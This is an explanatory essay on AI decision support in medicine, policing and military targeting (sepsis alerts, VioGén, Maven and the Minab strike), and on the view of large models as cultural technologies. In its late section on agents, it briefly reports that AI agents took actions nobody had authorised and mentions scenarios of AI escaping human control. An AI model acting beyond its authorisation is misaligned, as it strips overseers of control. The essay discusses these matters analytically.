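# AI in life-and-death decisions, and the argument that AI is a cultural technology

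## What it means for AI to influence a life-and-death decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) influences many decisions on which someone's life depends. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may have a deadly infection, transplant services to rank people who need a liver, police forces to estimate which women a violent partner will attack again, and armed forces to find and rank targets. In most of these settings, the software provides information or a recommendation, and a person still makes the formal decision. Such software is usually called decision support.

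People disagree about how much to fear AI in life-and-death decisions, and about what to fear. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the political scientist Henry Farrell, with others, argue that today's large AI models are cultural technologies, which are ways of passing on what other people know, as writing and print are. On their view, the popular fear of intelligent machines is misplaced. Whether their view resolves the disagreement when lives are at stake depends on what the software does in those decisions.

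Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure who arrived by ambulance at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, a few years ago. While the nurse Adam Hart was still listening to the ambulance report, the hospital's electronic system displayed an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. The software only flagged possible sepsis, and the protocol and the charge nurse turned that flag into an order to give fluids.

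In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer entered her answers to 35 yes-or-no questions into VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system for estimating the risk of further violence, and it returned "low risk". Police accepted the rating and Hemid went home without further protection, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. The software was used after the interview and before police decided how to protect her. A high rating brings patrols and monitoring of the aggressor's movements, while a low one brings mainly follow-up calls.

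On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US missile strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The official targeting database still listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst had remarked on changes at the site in 2019, but the remark was made in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the database and never reached commanders (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Planners were also using Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield.

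### Informing, recommending, acting

An AI system informs a decision when it describes a situation or predicts what will happen. It recommends when it proposes an action or ranks cases by priority. It acts when it carries out a step that no person has approved. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, make much the same distinction for weapons. Decision support leaves each decision to its user, while an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

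The sepsis alert in Nevada informed a decision, while VioGén both informs and ranks, since its five levels govern who gets help first. Maven informed too, but it also matched friendly units to targets and generated courses of action, down to the munitions. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express article that draws on American press reports, reports that Maven generated and prioritised targets while humans kept the final say, and that nothing in the reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. Systems that act are also being introduced in medicine. Scientific American mentions a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, and tools that can adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency-room queue with little human input.

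The same system can play different roles in a decision. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator must engage the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages without an operator. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that configuration and orders can matter as much as the system's internal workings.

A system can influence a decision without auto-fire, since even one that only informs people affects where they look. At one California hospital, policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Missing information also matters. Because the analyst's 2019 remark about Minab never reached the targeting database, the entry there still listed a naval facility.

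A recommendation can settle a decision even when nobody treats it as binding. Spanish police may overrule VioGén's risk rating but accept it about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* gives the same figure from a 2014 study. It also reports that Lina went to the police in January 2025 and was rated "medium", which means a follow-up within 30 days. A "high" rating means one within a week. Three weeks later, Lina died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner. Nobody can know whether an earlier visit would have saved her, but the rating determined how soon police had to follow up. Judges may rely less on the rating. One in Málaga describes it as only one of several factors she weighs when considering a restraining order.

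When a system acts on its own, people have already decided what counts as a target, over what area and for how long. If it then misidentifies a target, it attacks unless something stops it. With decision support, somebody must first believe the output and act on it, so safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard it. Hart could do so because the patient was in front of him, whereas a planner looking at a database entry has much less evidence to judge by.

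### Risk scores and language models

The word AI covers two quite different kinds of software in these cases. A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a person or thing to estimate how likely an outcome is. In its simplest form the model multiplies each answer *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Cut-off points then turn the total *s* into a category such as "low" or "high". VioGén works broadly this way. Its designers searched crime statistics, police records and earlier research for signs associated with repeat violence, and they gave more weight to some answers, such as those about an abuser's jealousy or suicidal tendencies. Israel's Lavender database reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. This account comes from unnamed intelligence officers, whose claims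 Fortune (2024) could not verify.

A large language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text. It generates text by repeatedly estimating which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to follow everything before it, and adding one. In an account of one of her talks, published by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik describes these systems as finding statistical patterns in vast archives of human material and recombining them.

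Scores are easier to check than a language model's replies. Designers fix in advance the one question a score is meant to answer, so anyone with the records can later compare the scores with what happened. A language model responds to whatever the user types, and its reply can change with the wording. There may also be no single outcome to check the reply against. Hospitals and armies are interested in both kinds of system. Stanford Medicine has a tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records in conversation, and Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose munitions.

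Confusing the two can also lead people to blame the wrong system. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, complains that coverage of the Minab bombing focused on the chatbot Claude when language models had nothing to do with the targeting. He blames the bombing on choices people made over many years.

### How to judge such a system

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test or model detects. The New York Times found the risk ratings of 98 Spanish women whose partners later killed them, and VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 "negligible" or "low". If a rating of "medium" or above counts as detection, the sensitivity was 43 out of 98, or about 44%. The interior ministry fairly objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that in other cases the killer was a different partner from the one the questionnaire covered.

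Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alarms that are correct. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that roughly half of the alerts he receives are false, which would put the value at about 50%. (This is one nurse's impression, and his employer, Kaiser Permanente, says that it tests its systems rigorously.)

The two measures can differ greatly when the outcome is rare. About 814,000 women in Spain have reported violence since 2007, and partners have killed at least 247 of them after a VioGén assessment, about 0.03%. A tool that detected 90% of such killings in advance and raised a false alarm for only 10% of the other women would identify 222 of the 247. It would also raise about 81,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 370 would be right. This is the difficulty the ministry means when it calls homicide too rare to predict accurately. The same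 arithmetic is a reason to distrust any single figure for "accuracy". Fortune's sources said Lavender was 90% accurate in identifying militants, which could mean that it found 90% of the militants or that 90% of the people it flagged were militants.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. A widely used sepsis model may have used doctors' suspicions as a proxy for sepsis. The model did no better than chance on data from before patients had any tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A model that relies on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis can perform well in evaluations without giving the doctor any warning.

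Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bloomberg reported, in its account of the Pentagon inquiry, that some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations against Iran, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays that account along with Palantir's answer that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a nearly opposite account from CNN's sources, who said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts that information needed re-checking, but commanders in a hurry set them aside. Both accounts rest on unnamed people, and both may be true of different officers. Outside experiments on human review, evidence of automation bias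 is often testimony, given after the event, about what someone had assumed.

### Three fears

The Templeton account of Gopnik's talk mentions three separate fears within a few lines: the US military's use of AI to plan attacks, machines that enslave or destroy humanity, and the erosion of people's agency and intelligence. Public debate often moves between them just as quickly, but evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

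Some people fear that a superintelligent machine will escape human control. Gopnik traces this fear to tales such as that of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, becomes uncontrollable. The events in Henderson, Madrid and Minab provide little evidence for or against this fear. VioGén, for example, is a weighted questionnaire, which cannot escape human control.

Another fear is that people will trust a fallible system with a fatal decision. The system doesn't have to be very intelligent to pose this danger, since bad weights or an old database are enough. In response, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls for rules that would stop AI-driven systems from being the "primary basis" of life-and-death decisions.

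If AI slowly damages knowledge and institutions, as some fear, that damage is harder to link to any one death. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report that covered VioGén, says the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of the duty to assess a woman's situation. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) similarly argues that over-reliance on computational models in war could displace the judgement that the law requires when a commander weighs expected civilian harm against military gain. It traces the habit of quantifying targets to the Vietnam War, which is some evidence that the problem predates AI. The introduction to the Scientific American special report on AI describes a milder version of the problem, in which assistance often turns into supervision and people must decide more and more often whether to trust a suggestion.

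These fears can be overstated in different ways. Someone who knows only Hemid's story will probably overestimate how often a low score ends in a killing. The more common failure is further harm, which about 14% of women rated "low" report. People can also exaggerate severity, since a vague alert on a ward may take ten minutes of a nurse's time and do the patient no harm. Or they may blame the wrong cause. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the strike at Minab. Bloomberg's later account lists heavy dependence on AI as one cause, along with old imagery, haste and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. I don't think the two accounts are exact opposites, if only because people decided to depend on the software. Legal responsibility is less in doubt. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that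 humans remain responsible for decisions to use force.

After Gopnik's talk, several listeners told the Templeton writer that Gopnik might be underestimating AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. She replied that she did not mean to minimise the stakes, and that the golem story is "a distraction from the real worries". She and the listeners were largely addressing different fears. Her argument addresses the fear that AI will escape human control, and it can fully answer that fear without reducing the fear that AI will make mistakes.

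### Compared with what?

A machine that makes fatal mistakes may still be better than the people or procedure it replaced, so in each case it should be compared with them rather than with perfection.

Before VioGén, Spanish investigations were "based on the experience of the policeman", according to Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who joined the project. Government figures show that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. But patrols and follow-up calls came with VioGén's score, so the figures don't show how much of the drop is due to the score itself. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, says its effectiveness remains unclear.

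Hospitals can sometimes run old and new systems side by side. UC Davis Health in California tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, alongside its existing monitors and dropped it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. By contrast, the American Medical Association reports that a sepsis alert called TREWS detected possible sepsis hours earlier, on average, than traditional methods, though a co-author of the TREWS study says that most earlier systems of this type had been wrong much more often than right.

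Comparing AI with human analysts is difficult in military targeting. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now old, and they don't account for the number of strikes. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and the expected number of wrong strikes is the error rate multiplied by the number of strikes. An army that halves its error rate but triples its strikes would make 50% more mistakes.

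The older procedure also had flaws. The database behind the Minab strike dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In the mid-2010s, some data of this kind on places such as Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating the critical targets there took more than a year. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected the record. A war plan made without AI would have started from the same wrong label, though it might have left more time to check the label. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had cut short work on finalising targets.

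## The argument that large AI models are cultural technologies

Gopnik contrasts the golem with another folktale, Stone Soup, in which travellers claim they can make soup from stones alone, and villagers add carrots, onions and chicken until it is a rich meal. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she told the story in Los Angeles to explain where a large language model gets its apparent knowledge. Millions of people wrote the text it learned from, and others labelled data and rated its answers. Combining their contributions can produce something richer than any of them offered alone, but on Gopnik's account this doesn't require an independent mind, just as the soup doesn't require magic stones.

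In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who has written with Gopnik, uses "cultural technology" to mean a technology that changes how knowledge passes between people, as writing, printing and sound recording did. This is narrower than the loose sense in which every technology is cultural because people learn it from one another. Shalizi compares language models to the card catalogues in which library users once looked up books. He thinks worrying that a model will grow into an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a catalogue going feral.

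Unlike card catalogues, large AI models can write essays and computer programs, so comparing the two requires an argument. That argument draws on psychology to explain how models learn and on social science to explain how markets and bureaucracies handle information.

### Copying and discovering

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, begin with two ways people learn. They copy what others know, and they discover new things by acting on the world and watching what happens. Copying succeeds when the copy is faithful, whether or not the original was true. Discovery depends on evidence, which can overturn earlier beliefs. The two can conflict. Children who copy a sequence of actions often copy the pointless steps too, which helps them learn complicated skills quickly but leaves them without understanding why the skills work.

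The main training of a language model rewards it for matching text that people have written and does not check whether that text is true. Yiu and colleagues conclude that such models are very powerful imitation engines. They also object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the model normally tells true from false, whereas in their view it produces true and false statements in the same way.

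To test the distinction, they gave children, adults and language models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options for that problem were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but which doesn't help, a teapot, whose round base one can trace, and a stove. They also asked separately which object goes best with a compass. On that easier question, 42 children aged three to seven chose the associated object 88% of the time, 30 adults 85%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 83%. On the problems, adults found the useful object 96% of the time, children 85% and GPT-4 76%. The other models did worse. An older one, text-davinci-003, found it only 9% of the time, far below the 33% that guessing would give, evidently because it kept choosing associated objects like the ruler.

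The children's lead over GPT-4 is about nine percentage points, which could be due to chance. The standard error is roughly five points, assuming the two results are independent. The adults' lead of 20 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

Another set of experiments used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. The machine and the word are both invented, which stops anyone from answering from memory. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. When the researchers described the children's results to language models, the models failed to infer the rule. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by acting and receiving rewards, also struggled despite far more training than the children had, so the ability to act was not enough either.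 Some language models cited the researchers' own published articles on blickets as the source of their answers, so the puzzle was no longer new to them.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are not a sound basis for judging current systems. Yiu and colleagues wanted to find out which abilities a system can acquire from text and images alone and which require contact with the world, rather than to set up a contest between children and machines.

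### From culture to institutions

Gopnik and Shalizi then extended the argument with Farrell and the sociologist James Evans. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science in 2025, compares large models with markets, bureaucracies and elections as well as with print. A social technology, in this sense, is an arrangement that coordinates many people by simplifying information about them. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist, political scientist and early AI researcher, who argued that individuals can process very little information by themselves and so rely on outside arrangements to do much of the processing.

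Prices, election results and gross domestic product (GDP) are all coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a complex reality and discard the rest. Prices are the standard example. Someone who buys copper does not need to know about a strike at the mine, because the price has already gone up. Nobody can reconstruct a country's economic life from its GDP. Farrell and colleagues call such representations lossy, engineers' term for image files that save space by discarding detail.

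A large model, they argue, does something similar with text and pictures. It holds a compressed, imperfect representation of an enormous body of writing. Users can do things with that writing that they couldn't do with a library, such as turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor or condensing ornate prose. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers whose ratings shaped the model's replies.

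Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are cultural technologies, and they treat how much the models matter as a separate question. Steam power transformed culture but was not a cultural technology, while Wikipedia is a cultural technology whose effects may turn out to be limited.

Shalizi writes, more bluntly than the joint paper did, that language models "aren't agents with beliefs, desires and intentions". Telling a model to "be an agent" produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, but he doesn't think this makes the model an agent.

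### Who loses when information is lost

Coarse-graining can fail badly when the discarded detail matters. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. Those variables looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market, which the banks paid little attention to, and the result was the 2008 financial crisis.

The loss harms some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and they kept the difference in price. Farmers suspected they were being cheated but found it hard to fight a scheme that looked purely technical. A person whom an AI model misdescribes may find the description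 even harder to challenge, because the developers often can't list which features the model ignores.

People also change their behaviour in response to how they are represented. When the Chinese leadership promoted provincial officials partly for economic growth, some officials inflated their growth figures. If their superiors used a language model to summarise reports from below, officials would have a reason to write reports that the model would summarise favourably. It is hard to predict whether the officials or their superiors would gain.

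Language models translate well between jargons, which could help institutions understand each other. Branches of the US armed forces, for example, use different terms for similar things, so the Pentagon runs a programme to agree on definitions. But some of these differences in wording reflect differences in how the branches operate, which a smooth translation could hide until an operation was under way.

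A model also cannot settle a choice between goals that have no common measure. Training can minimise a number, but someone first has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to save one life, or how much delay is acceptable for one more check. That decision is political, even when it appears in the software as a weight or a cut-off point.

### Why rare cases fare worse

Developers usually train a statistical model by adjusting it until its average error over the training examples is as small as they can make it. If a common group makes up 95% of the examples and a rare group 5%, the average error *E* is

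E = 0.95 × E(common) + 0.05 × E(rare)

Lowering the error rate in the common group by one percentage point improves the average as much as lowering it in the rare group by 19 points. So when a change would help one group and hurt the other, training tends to favour the common group.

In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients take a drug that suppresses fever, and a model has to flag infections using only each patient's temperature. Of the 950 patients not taking the drug, 95 have an infection. Ninety of those 95 have a temperature above 38°C, as do 15 patients without an infection. Of the 50 patients taking the drug, ten have an infection, but only two of those ten have a temperature above 38°C. None of the 40 without an infection do.

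A model that flags everyone above 38°C classifies 972 of the 1,000 patients correctly. It catches 95% of infections in the large group and 20% in the small one. Suppose lowering the cut-off to 37.5°C would catch seven more infections in the small group but raise 100 more false alarms in the large one. The average error would go up, so training would keep the 38°C cut-off.

The model's output would not show any of this. Of the 893 patients with a temperature of 38°C or less, 13 have an infection, so a model that reports probabilities would give all 893 a risk of about 1.5%. That is right on average, but the true figure for patients on the drug is eight in 48, or about 17%. Adding the drug to the records would help, though with only ten infections to learn from, the model's estimate for these patients would still be unreliable.

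Language models have a similar problem. They handle unfamiliar prompts by smoothing, which means treating a new context like similar ones from the training data. As Shalizi explains, smoothing lets a model give a sensible-looking answer to a prompt that wasn't in its training data, where a cruder statistical method might return a blank. Smoothing also determines which distinctions the model ignores. Unlike a blank, a fluent answer doesn't alert the user when the training data contained few similar cases.

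A model's own probabilities don't reliably help either. Yiu and colleagues point out that they don't separate ignorance, which more data could reduce, from chance. An even split between two diagnoses could mean that such patients fall into two equal groups, or that the model was trained on hardly any of them. A doctor would want to know which, and researchers are working on methods that would flag the difference.

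Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. Their concern is that culture may become more uniform, but the same tendency could also lead to the death of a patient whose case is unusual. A model with fixed weights applies the pattern it has already learned. Human officials also miss unusual cases, but they can notice that something is odd, ask a colleague and reconsider how a rule applies, as Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter.

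### What the authors do not claim

Large models can still do harm if they are cultural technologies. Farrell and colleagues write that treating them this way "increases rather than decreases their potential impact". Print helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and it also spread rumour and libel. Farrell and colleagues list misinformation, bias and the concentration of power among the reasonable worries that earlier cultural technologies raised and that now apply to AI.

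They also don't expect the problems to solve themselves. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, while markets acquired deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These countervailing institutions worked unevenly, needed continual revision and existed only because people worked long and deliberately to create them. Gopnik remarked in Los Angeles that even a hot-dog stand has to comply with all sorts of regulations. She wants legislatures to regulate AI, with rules similar to those on libel and liability that make clear who is responsible for misinformation.

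Farrell and colleagues do not rule out artificial agents. Human brains perceive the world, revise their beliefs and set new goals, so the authors see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do the same one day. Some robots already attempt it. In early 2025 the authors considered all such systems very far from human abilities, and they denied that giving large models more data and computing power would close the gap.

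Farrell and colleagues object to what both enthusiasts and alarmists say about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or emerging AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They think both groups have promoted a story in which large models are about to become superintelligent agents, and that this story distracts people from present problems. The claim about distraction is empirical, and surveys and experiments can test it. Its truth doesn't depend on whether large models are cultural technologies.

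### AI as normal technology

A month after the Science paper, two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), published *AI as Normal Technology*, a different argument against planning around a superintelligence. They intend the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They use "normal" to reject treating AI as something like a separate species, and they also apply the word to technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

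The prediction depends on how slowly inventions spread. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the later stages of building products with it, such as an AI code editor, early adoption, and finally adaptation by people and organisations. He warns that a model's test results don't show whether products built on it are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI systems could become superintelligent by improving their own design, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie largely outside the design.

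In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) compares their essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until the systems escape human control. He sides with neither. He argues that the great transformation some people expect from AI began with the Industrial Revolution and is still going on, and that AI is its latest stage.

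Farrell rejects the picture of AI as a superintelligence with its own agenda, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology. They disagree about which earlier technologies are the best guide. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, whereas the Science paper says that cultural and social technologies have markedly different effects from steam or electricity. Comparing AI with electricity raises questions about how fast it will spread and what stands in its way, while comparing it with bureaucracy raises questions about what the system leaves out of its records and who suffers for it. Farrell says that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, make few specific arguments about social consequences, though they acknowledge that powerful technologies have unpredictable ones.

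The two views also depend on different evidence. If AI spread through the economy in two years, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong, but large models could still be cultural technologies. Even if adoption is slow on average, a single hospital or army could adopt AI very quickly, and the speed that matters to a patient or civilian is the local one.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society resilient to many kinds of shock. They argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, observes that this argument does not apply to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes. Hospitals and armies therefore cannot use it to justify avoiding regulation. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that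 Narayanan and Kapoor's essay answers the wrong question. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

### Seeing a mind behind the text

If large models are not minds, Farrell and colleagues suggest, stories may partly explain why users tend to treat them as minds. People have always passed on information through invented characters, and the authors call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. However, people who heard those stories knew that the characters were not real.

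In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell (2025) describes a fuller explanation, which he calls interactionist. It draws on the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who holds that ideas survive when they fit the ways human brains interpret the world. Brains readily detect agents. The anthropologist Scott Atran argues that natural selection favoured quick detection of predators, prey and protectors, and that people therefore see faces in clouds, hear voices in the wind and believe in gods. Speech is an especially strong cue that an agent is present. Until recently, almost every sentence people encountered came from someone who meant something by it, so people listen as though there is someone who means what they hear.

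It is less clear whether this makes people easy to fool. Sperber and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argue that people are fairly good at spotting flaws in others' arguments. Mercier and others therefore expect AI to produce less convincing misinformation than many fear. But this vigilance developed for dealing with human speakers, who may have a reason to deceive. A language model has no such motive to detect, and its errors tend to be plausible because it generates whatever is likely to come next. Two other scholars have proposed the "modal drift hypothesis", that people's sense of what sounds true will gradually diverge from what is true as machine text becomes more common. Farrell, who reports the hypothesis, offers no measurements that would confirm it.

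The interactionist account may help to explain automation bias when a system communicates in sentences, but it is less useful when the output is a number or a colour on a screen. An officer may accept a "low risk" rating from VioGén because she trusts the ministry that built it, without imagining that anyone is speaking to her.

### When models act

Here, an agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings and adjusting to the results. The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered questions, so it was easy to deny that they were agents. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, describes how companies now sell systems that carry out multi-step tasks across different programs. These systems can write code and rewrite it until it works, and other agents can check the results. Salvaggio, himself a critic of the AI industry, warns other critics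 not to deny that such systems have improved.

These systems make it harder to distinguish copying from discovering. When a model runs a program and receives an error message, it gets new information about something outside itself, which can show that its first attempt was wrong. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that language models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. This may well be true of a model that only continues a text. But if developers put the same model in a loop with a test that its code must pass, the whole system behaves rather like a thermostat, because it detects that it has missed a target and acts until it reaches it. Developers also now train models partly through reinforcement learning, which uses feedback on whether their attempts succeed. Yiu and colleagues themselves placed some forms of reinforcement learning closer to truth-seeking than to imitation.

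Defenders of the argument can reply that what an agent finds out during a task usually stays in the text of that task and doesn't change the underlying model. When someone asked Gopnik what would make her revise her view, she described a system that could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result, as a two-year-old does. Today's coding agents partly fit that description, but they explore files and programs rather than the physical world, and without added memory they start afresh on the next task.

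Shalizi's remark that a model told to "be an agent" only produces suitable text is also less reassuring when a computer carries out commands in that text. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, whose work Farrell discusses, compare a chatbot to an actor who can play a vast range of roles, including the rogue AI of science fiction. They think there is no true self behind the roles. Still, if a model played a reckless character with access to a hospital's ordering system, the pharmacy would receive real orders.

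The Science paper allowed that future systems might be agents, but called them hypothetical and said that large models were no more agents than card catalogues were. It may have been right that scale alone would not produce agents. But developers have since added tools, feedback loops and new kinds of training, and the comparison to a card catalogue fits the resulting systems poorly.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had taken actions that nobody had authorised. These events don't prove that the agents had intentions, and those who see AI as a social technology can reply that large-scale harm doesn't require intentions, since markets and bureaucracies ruin people without having any. In an older essay that Farrell quotes, Shalizi says markets and bureaucracies have a "drive" to expand, because "purpose" would make them sound too human. Salvaggio similarly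 argues that when AI produces software faster than anyone can review it, the software does damage through negligence. He imagines a rural town that uses such code to schedule rubbish collection and then discovers that the program has been sending residents' requests to a file that it deletes every night.

This reply explains how a mindless system can do harm, but it also makes the cultural-technology argument much less reassuring than it seemed. People who fear losing control of AI mainly fear being unable to stop it, whether or not it wants anything, so comparing it to a market that nobody can stop does not comfort them.

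Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, question the idea that a system either has agency or lacks it. Drawing on anthropology and sociology, they argue that agency arises when others treat someone as able to act and as answerable for the results, rather than being a property of an individual. The ability to act, which they call flexibility, includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Being answerable means that others can praise or blame the agent, recognise its right to act and hold it to its duties. They examined six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six covered control, but only one included any element of accountability.

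By this standard, today's AI agents are hardly agents. Blaming one achieves little when its model cannot learn from the blame, and its explanations of its actions may have little to do with how it produced them. Timaite and Castelle also see a danger in the word "agent". If the public accepts that a model acted by itself, the company that built and sold it can more easily avoid liability. They call this "agency washing". They also all but guaranteed that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", but within weeks of that year's end Salvaggio was describing agents as a central fact of the industry.

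Their theory is most useful for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong, and less useful for predicting whether it will. They propose that society license AI systems to act only within limits and with someone responsible for them, and they note that California has both granted and revoked such permission for self-driving vehicles. To decide well whether to grant or revoke it, officials need to know how a car behaves when nobody is steering, which depends on the car and the road regardless of who is liable for a crash.

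## Hospital alerts for sepsis

People can measure how an AI system behaves in use regardless of who is answerable for it, and hospitals have done this on a large scale for sepsis alerts. In sepsis, the response to an infection goes out of control and damages the body's own organs. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites estimates of about 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, close to a third of all deaths. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) reports nearly a million American hospital stays for sepsis a year, with an in-hospital death rate of 12.5% to 15%.

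Doctors treat sepsis mainly with antibiotics and fluids, which work better when given early. Once blood pressure has collapsed, organs can fail one after another, and effective antibiotics within the first hour improve the odds of survival. But early signs such as fever and confusion fit many other illnesses, and a blood culture, the laboratory test for microbes in the blood, is slow and misses many infections. An alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis, which is also when the patient's record contains the least evidence of it.

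### From a patient's record to an alarm

Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the software took vital signs, laboratory results and other entries from a patient's record and calculated a new score. The first version used logistic regression, which converts the weighted total *s* of a simple risk score into a probability *p*:

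p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The probability is near zero when *s* is strongly negative and near one when it is strongly positive. Each hospital chose the score at which the software would raise an alarm. A low threshold produces more alerts, but a high one may miss some patients (MedCity News, 2021).

To set the weights, Epic needed records of past patients labeled by whether they had sepsis. It relied on hospital billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Billing codes are a coarse-graining in Farrell and colleagues' sense. They sort hospital stays into categories for payment but don't record the hour a patient began to deteriorate, which is what an early warning has to predict.

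The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which could help explain why it seemed to rely on doctors' suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 comment, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

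Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays (6,971) and missed 67% of those with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552).

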